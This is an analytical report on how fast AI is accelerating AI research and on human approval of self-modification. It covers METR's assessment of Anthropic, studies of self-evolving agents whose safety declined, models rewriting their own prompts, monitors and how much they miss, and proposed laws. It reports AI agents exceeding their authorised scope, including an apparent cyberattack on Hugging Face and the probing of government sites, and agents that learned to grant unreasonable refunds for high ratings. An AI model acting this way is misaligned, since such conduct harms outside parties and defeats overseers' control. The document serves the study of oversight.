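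*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was more specific, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

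METR published that review on 5 November, together with a much larger piece of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the larger work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

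They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

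METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though it called this number very uncertain.

In October 2026, Anthropic's development was still AI-assisted, with people running the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, but that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But development was moving at roughly the speed that marks the start of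 a different stage under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August 2026, measures the division of labour more directly. But Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work, however closely a human supervises it. A rise to 60% would show that people were delegating more, but not whether they read the results before adopting them, which is what someone deciding about approval most needs to know.

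### How much weight can the estimate bear?

The headline figure depends a good deal on how one calculates it.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

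A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far past its threshold. The figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the recent jump comes from the earlier scores being too low.

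The system card for Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the result unsurprising but accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders checking the claim against public models alone would therefore lack the data that best support it.

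METR also says the index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But the figure may soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

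The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

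McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. I don't think this is just an excuse, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and on its willingness to report things that Anthropic would rather it didn't. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence of that willingness.

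The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. The other 20% would have happened anyway, so without AI the rate would have been 1.18 times the old one. Progress is then only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. Read strictly, the policy requires progress to be double what it would be without AI, as well as double the best earlier rate. With AI's share at 80%, total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 to qualify. The policy's requirement that AI account for a "substantial" part of the doubling suggests that Anthropic intends something looser. The company has a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, because careful people can read the policy as requiring either 2 or 2.7.

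Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and was giving her own opinion. She also argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds, in three steps:

1. Growth in computing power hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. They must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
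2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output depends on the square root of each, so going 3 times as fast with the same computing power takes 9 times as much research work. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so it takes still more work to keep up the pace. This brings Cotra to about 10.

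On this estimate, researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave a similar figure, about 12, with the newest internal model. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. The second step of the estimate also assumes that computing power and researchers' work matter equally. The result would be higher if computing power mattered more, and lower if it mattered less.

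If Cotra is even roughly right, though, human approval is holding up more work. A reviewer who takes three days over a proposal used to delay three days of a colleague's work, and may now delay what would once have been a month's. That makes the loss from delay about ten times larger in the earlier formula for the value of a review, but nobody has shown that bad changes have become rarer or less harmful. A company looking only at the delay would conclude that it should review less.

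### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its official position quickly that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

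Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on expectations as well as observations.

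Acting on forecasts is sensible because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waited for them would always add its safeguards late. Anthropic can tighten its safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, which is in a way the opposite of relying on a clean record. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much it expected research to accelerate and when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't discuss.

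Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of the determination and would publish more. McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the pace of progress within the company, where it stood relative to the policy, and new safety measures. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that as Claude speeds up the company's work, it may "lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where they become hard for any group of people to understand and control. People can't meaningfully approve changes to a process they can't see. Anthropic plans to respond with the logging and AI analysis described above. The policy therefore adds monitoring as human understanding declines, but doesn't require the company to slow down so that its reviewers can catch up.

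### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. It also says development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, and in September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Applying safety cases to training would improve oversight of self-modification. If a company only has to argue that a model is safe before releasing it, the model may already have spent months helping to build the next one. Requiring the argument before a training run could stop a bad change before it gets into any weights. It would still matter a great deal who had to be convinced. The principle about confidence has the same weakness, because a company under pressure to move fast can easily become confident.

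OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, set two levels for AI self-improvement in its April 2025 version. A model reached "High" if it had the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is much closer to the pledge Anthropic dropped, but it applied at a fivefold speed-up instead of a doubling. With progress that fast, there might be very little time left to work out the safeguards.

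Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also distinguishes between AI that speeds up AI research and AI that could replace the researchers. One level covers models that have substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates. Another covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. For models that reach these levels, the company extended its safety case reviews to cover large-scale deployments inside Google as well as public releases. The review is supposed to happen before the model starts work, which is earlier than Anthropic's 30-day analysis.

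All three companies' thresholds call for extra precautions as AI does more. None of the companies specifies how low reviewers' catch rate must fall, or what failure rate an AI must demonstrate, before engineers can stop approving its changes to training code. Anthropic measured catch rates in its experiment with dangerous commands, and it could run a similar experiment on the engineers who approve changes to Claude.

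## What happens when oversight is loosened too early?

If a company stops requiring approval before its AI is ready, the AI could become slightly less safe with each change until the combined effect matters. It could also take a single severely harmful action, or people could permanently lose control of AI development. The evidence for these harms is very uneven. Researchers have measured a gradual decline in safety in several experiments. AI agents have also committed serious unauthorised acts, though none is known to have resulted from self-modification. The case for a permanent loss of control rests mostly on argument.

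### Agents that get better at their work and less safe

In July 2025, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* noted that no benchmark tracked an agent's safety over a long period of self-modification. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) soon filled part of that gap by testing the safety of systems before and after they improved without human approval. The table gives three of its results.

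| What changed | How it changed | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks generated from its own failures | Risky tasks in which it completed the unsafe action | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of programming tasks | Harmful coding requests it refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A program spent 20 rounds searching for a better sequence of steps for a coding agent | Harmful coding requests it refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

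SEAgent began as UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a small open model that already completed the unsafe action in about two out of five risky tasks. Self-training made it worse: it carried out harmful instructions that it used to refuse, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. The coding agent's decline is more striking because it had refused almost all harmful requests before it began storing lessons.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) also cites the SEAgent figures, its only example of this problem in agents that work through a screen. The figures come from the same experiment, so the citation isn't a second confirmation. Jiang leaves open whether a system that improves itself without a human veto can stay safe.

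Safety can decline steadily or suddenly. Shao and colleagues checked two models every 10 steps while the models trained on coding tasks they had set themselves, and safety drifted downwards over 200 steps. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then got much worse by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Someone who checked this agent at round 50 and next at round 100 would have missed 40 rounds of bad refunds.

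Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write and reuse their own tools, and judged 65.5% of the cases unsafe on average. That figure has no baseline, so it shows that the agents wrote or used tools carelessly, but not that self-modification made them more careless.

Memory can make an agent less safe even if every stored experience is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn from ordinary tasks without changing the models' weights. All seven became less safe on each of three benchmarks. On a test of harmful requests to a web-browsing agent, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To rule out confusion from longer prompts, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length in a second version of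 the experiment. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the requests, compared with 51% with the experience.

They attribute this to the memory filling up with examples of how to get things done and containing nothing about when to decline. A household robot's note on how to light a stove helps it cook dinner, but would help it just as much if somebody asked it to start a fire. Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

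Some of the decline in safety comes from greater competence rather than lost caution. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where an agent went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the main cause was that the agent had learned from experience to format its output properly, so it could complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. Part of the original agent's apparent safety was therefore incompetence, which any successful improvement will tend to remove.

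*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their instructions, memory or tools with paired agents that couldn't. The updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the paired agents failed none. The gap is partly due to how the tests were chosen, because the researchers searched for ones that the updating agent would fail and the paired agent would pass. Across all the versions of the tests tried during this search, the updating agents failed 32% and the paired agents 24%, which is a fairer comparison but still comes from a search for failures. The updating agents also completed more of the final tasks, 47% compared with 36%, so a company that measured only task completion would have considered the updates an improvement.

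### Would a reviewer have stopped these changes?

None of these experiments compared the results with what a human approver would have allowed, so they don't show how much harm approval would have prevented. That probably depends on the change. One agent in *SEABench* wrote a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional when it should have been the default. A careful engineer who read the tool would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

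A reviewer would find it much harder to reject the workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment, because making three attempts at each task and picking the best sounds like good practice. The workflow became less safe because the selection step could favour a more detailed answer even when the details were harmful. A reviewer would have learned nothing from reading SEAgent's new weights.

For changes like these, the reviewer needs a safety test of both the old and new versions. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 160 risky tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a decline as large as SEAgent's. Running that many is quite practical, but if the same decline happens one percentage point at a time, detecting each step takes about 38,000 tasks per version. This is another reason to compare each version with the one people first approved, not only the previous one.

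Repairing the damage later seems to work poorly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training helped one of the self-trained models even less, raising its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%. Restoring a saved version would be a better fix, though it can't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

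### Models that keep rewriting their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied what models do when they can rewrite their own instructions as often as they like without human approval. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation). In each round, it drafted new instructions, tried them in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted them or declared that no further change would help.

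Six models each did this three times under each of three directives, for 54 runs in total. One directive set no goal, one told the model to make itself happier, and one told it to make itself better, whatever it took that to mean. Runs normally ended after 20 rounds if the model hadn't stopped by then. The table shows how many runs the model ended itself.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
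|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the directive. That is true of the Claude models and GPT-4o, but the directive clearly mattered for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. Grok-4's "better" runs hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 rounds, so they might have stopped eventually. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still hadn't stopped.

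The values the models wrote down were much more uniform. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most runs, usually from the first version onwards. With no goal set, no model wrote anything about seeking power or deceiving people.

This is mildly reassuring, but it is evidence about wording, not behaviour. The weights also never changed, so the same trained model wrote every version. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, and each one's final instructions were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The stability therefore probably came from the weights. A system that retrains itself, as SEAgent did, would be changing the weights that seem to have kept these values in place.

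The models were also bad at judging their own changes. Stroganov sampled 20 of GPT-4o's changes and compared answers written under the old and new instructions. A judge that didn't know which was which had no reliable preference in any of the 20 cases. For GPT-5.1, the old version won 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one won 3. The judge was the same model running on its earlier instructions, so this doesn't measure quality objectively, but even the model that wrote the changes evidently didn't prefer them. GPT-4o called one of its revisions a "remarkable evolution" although it had mostly swapped some adjectives. In 631 notes about changes intended as self-improvements, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

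A reviewer in an approval scheme therefore can't rely on the proposer's account of why a change helps. Useless changes also take up her time. GPT-4o's 101 revisions, which had no detectable benefit, would have taken her about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each.

The study is small, with three runs per condition, and covers models from 2024 and 2025 that could change only their instructions. It can't show whether a system that modifies its weights or designs its successor would keep its values or stop modifying itself when it should. Poor self-assessment is the finding most likely to apply to such systems, because the effects of retraining are much harder to judge than those of a reworded instruction.

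### What OpenAI did after its agents overstepped

AI agents acted outside their authorised scope several times in 2026, including in a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). These incidents involved models that a company had trained and deployed, while the experiments on self-modification took place in test environments. Neither documents real-world harm from an unapproved self-modification. Such harm could be hard to recognise because it might look like the result of an ordinary mistake unless the company kept records linking the agent's behaviour to an earlier change.

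OpenAI's response is still useful evidence, because the company tightened its oversight and then had to decide when to loosen it again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access to the model, then withdrew access after it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. If something looks wrong, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

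Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This order was sensible, and the restored access was more closely supervised than the original. But the criterion for restoring it was that the safeguards had improved and the remaining failures seemed minor. OpenAI published no catch rate and no minimum that the monitor had to reach. If it replayed 20 situations, for example, and saw no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about 14%. The replay also tested for known failures, although access had been withdrawn because of unknown ones. OpenAI graded the severity of the misses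 itself, and at least one that it called minor would have been quite disruptive if the command hadn't timed out.

The training pauses had a different trigger. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while developing a model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, which is much more cautious than waiting for proof of it.

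OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and gave the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for concern. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

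Those pauses have ended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, ten days after saying it needed "more evidence of alignment". Ten days may have been enough, since some of the work had begun earlier, but almost any favourable result would meet that condition.

OpenAI supported its September release of Astra with much more specific evidence. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company acknowledged that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what its evaluations can show. Improvement over the previous model is also a weak standard, because growing use can cancel out a lower rate of misbehaviour.

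The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported another pause that month, saying that OpenAI would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This was broader than the August pause because it covered using the models as well as training them. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders have no way to tell when that condition is met. The pause was still in force at the time of the report.

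Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest criterion in the sequence, because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than improvements in safeguards, and because failing it had real consequences. It would also be a good criterion for self-modification, since an agent that doesn't reliably respect the limits of an ordinary task shouldn't adopt changes to its own code without approval. But a decision about public release doesn't settle whether the company may use a model internally to help build the next one.

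In all these decisions, OpenAI chose the criteria and judged whether it had met them. Under its framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who decide when to resume therefore work for the company that loses money and time during a pause.

### Is oversight easier to remove than to restore?

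One argument that oversight is hard to restore once loosened is that companies come to depend on working without it. A company can drop a review in an afternoon and save time immediately. It will then probably use that time to do more work with AI, and the extra work makes the review harder to bring back.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly reliance on AI agents can grow. At the start of 2026, its median researcher by agent usage made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using them daily and consuming more than $600 worth of AI computation a day. Fortune reported that the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

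Suppose it takes a person half an hour to review one agent-workday properly. At 3.1 agent-workdays per person, reviewing everything would take about an hour and a half, or 19%, of each person's eight-hour day. That is a lot of time, but possible. If the company dropped review and its agents' work then grew tenfold with the same staff, reviewing everything would take each person more than 15 hours a day. To get back to 19%, the company would have to give up 90% of its agents' work. The reviewers might also be out of practice by then.

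Competition makes this worse. A company that restores human approval while its rivals don't will fall behind, and faster the more work its agents do. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. This can happen even if every company would prefer that everyone review more, because each may be unwilling to go first.

Companies may also build systems in ways that make oversight harder to restore. In *SEABench*, a monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Such a monitor works only if it can read the model's reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reported fears that a method OpenAI used to make Astra more efficient could hasten the loss of readable reasoning. If several generations of models and tools come to depend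 on such a design, a company may have to train a different model to restore it.

In the extreme version of the argument, AI systems themselves prevent people from restoring control. The evidence above includes no case of this, but that is only weakly reassuring, because by the time clear evidence appeared, people might no longer be able to act on it.

Oversight did come back in 2026. OpenAI withdrew a useful model from its own researchers, stopped important training runs while competing with other companies, and gave up a planned release. Competition did not make these steps impossible. Dependence on AI may even give a company a reason to restore oversight, since it has more to lose if its agents become unreliable.

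This is a good reply to the claim that companies never restore oversight, but it doesn't show that they could do so after a full handover. OpenAI still had people who understood its systems well enough to find the problems and redesign the safeguards. The August training pause also lasted only two weeks, which is little evidence of whether a company would accept a six-month delay or give up most of its agents' work. OpenAI mainly restored monitoring and security, with a person stepping in when the monitor raised an alarm. It didn't start requiring a person to approve every change.

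OpenAI also had incidents to react to. A decline like SEAgent's might not produce one until the agent had gone through many more versions. Without an incident, a company would have to restore oversight because of a slowly worsening test score, while its product sold well and its competitors kept advancing. None of the 2026 decisions tested whether a company would do that.

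## What laws would keep humans in charge of AI development?

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a person to approve changes an AI system makes to itself. The closest rule is in medicine, where manufacturers need the FDA's authorisation for significant changes to a device's AI. Members of Congress and the head of Anthropic have proposed stricter rules for AI development, but they disagree about what to forbid, when to lift the restriction and who should decide.

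### What existing laws cover

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to require human approval before people act on a system's output, but they did not apply this rule to changes in the system.

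Article 14 of the EU AI Act wouldn't cover most of the self-modification that worries people. It applies only to high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not building AI. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market or into service. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but they aren't required to have a person approve each change. The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, also haven't taken effect yet.

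California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with how AI companies use their own models. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require the framework to include human approval, but developers must follow what they publish. If a company's framework said that an engineer must approve every change to its training code, California could fine the company for skipping that step. But the company could delete the rule if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

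New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three, but Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough and wants binding rules like those for aircraft.

### What the bills would forbid

The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model in an emergency. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, one possible trigger is an AI system altering its own safety restrictions without authorisation, but the government could act only after the change had happened. The bill applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from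 it, so it might not cover a new model that a company used only to build its next one until the company released it.

Congressman Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would intervene earlier. Khanna announced the plan on 28 September 2026 and gave CNBC a summary before introducing the bill. As Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that alter their main goals, or the systems that contain them or shut them down, "on their own". Both bans would last until the government had set up safeguards and an agency had approved the activity. A new agency would write the safety rules and license the training and deployment of frontier (the most capable) models. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment could face criminal charges.

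This proposal is closest to the Beijing red line, because self-improvement would remain illegal until someone in authority allowed it. But the agency would approve an activity, not necessarily each change. Depending on its rules, one approval might cover thousands of modifications, much as the FDA approves a plan for future updates to a medical device.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) that combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or that someone could easily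 modify to do either. Companies that broke the rules could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. A superintelligence would be illegal even if people had approved every step of its development, while a modest system that rewrote its own code could be legal once the pause ended. The definition of superintelligence is also so broad that a court might have to decide whether it covers some of today's models, which already match people at many tasks.

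When Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, his office argued that AI companies had talked about pausing but taken no meaningful steps to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That seems unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, though only for two weeks.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In late September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any limits on AI would be voluntary, and President Trump said the companies would police each other, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress,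 so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing five elements for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. They would also have to submit to independent tests, and the government could block unsafe models. In addition, they would have to host embedded evaluators, observe a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Amodei had suggested a speed limit in September, but as a subject for international talks.

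The speed limit is a waiting period after a company finishes a frontier model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days and would let regulators extend this, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During those two weeks, Anthropic may still use the new model for alignment, security and safety research.

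Suppose a company needs B days to build a successor once it can use its latest model, and must first wait w days. If it does no useful work on the successor during the wait, then:

Generations per year = 365 / (B + w)

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
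| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait slows fast development more than slow development, so the control rod is a fair comparison. If a successor takes six months to build, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations by a quarter. If it takes a week, the same wait reduces it by about 90%. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. A 14-day wait would hardly be a limit, since it would allow 26.

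The real delay would usually be shorter than the 60-day wait, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers would do what would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back only 30 days. If the new model makes research only 20% faster, the delay is 10 days. The wait therefore delays research most after a big jump in ability, which is also when people most need time to examine the model.

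A company could also make each generation a bigger step, because the limit restricts the number of successive models, not how much more capable each one may be. The limit doesn't cover changes to prompts, tools and code between generations either, so an agent could still rewrite its own instructions many times a day.

### Would reviewers get usable time?

Fourteen days contain about ten working days, which is enough time to run a large set of automatic tests and investigate some of the failures, but not enough for slower work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A review of one model might take less time, because METR was studying how fast the whole company was moving, but it could also involve learning how the model was trained.

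Even so, the time would be valuable because it would come before the new model could influence its successor. A model could still influence its successor during a delay in public release, such as the one from February to June that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the new model can start capability research after 14 days even if reviewers haven't finished, whereas an approval gate blocks a change until someone approves it. The proposed law would be stronger if regulators could extend the wait whenever reviewers needed longer, but regulators would have to notice the problem and act in time. A safer rule would set a minimum wait and require someone independent to sign off before the model could be used. Amodei has separately proposed letting the government block unsafe models, which could provide part of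 this protection if it applied to internal use.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What lifts the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's planned ban | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or controls on their own | Federal safeguards, plus approval of the activity | A new federal agency |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | A working agency with rules and a review process | The agency, once Congress creates it |
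| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Nothing in the bill | Congress, by passing another law |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass | Nobody, unless regulators extend the wait |
| Anthropic's own speed limit | The same | 14 days pass | Anthropic |

Khanna's ban and the Sanders and Casar pause both put the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. If the agency never finished its rules, the restriction would stay in place. This protects against neglect much better than a restriction that expires on a set date, but a slow or badly funded agency could hold up useful research for years.

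### Checking what companies do

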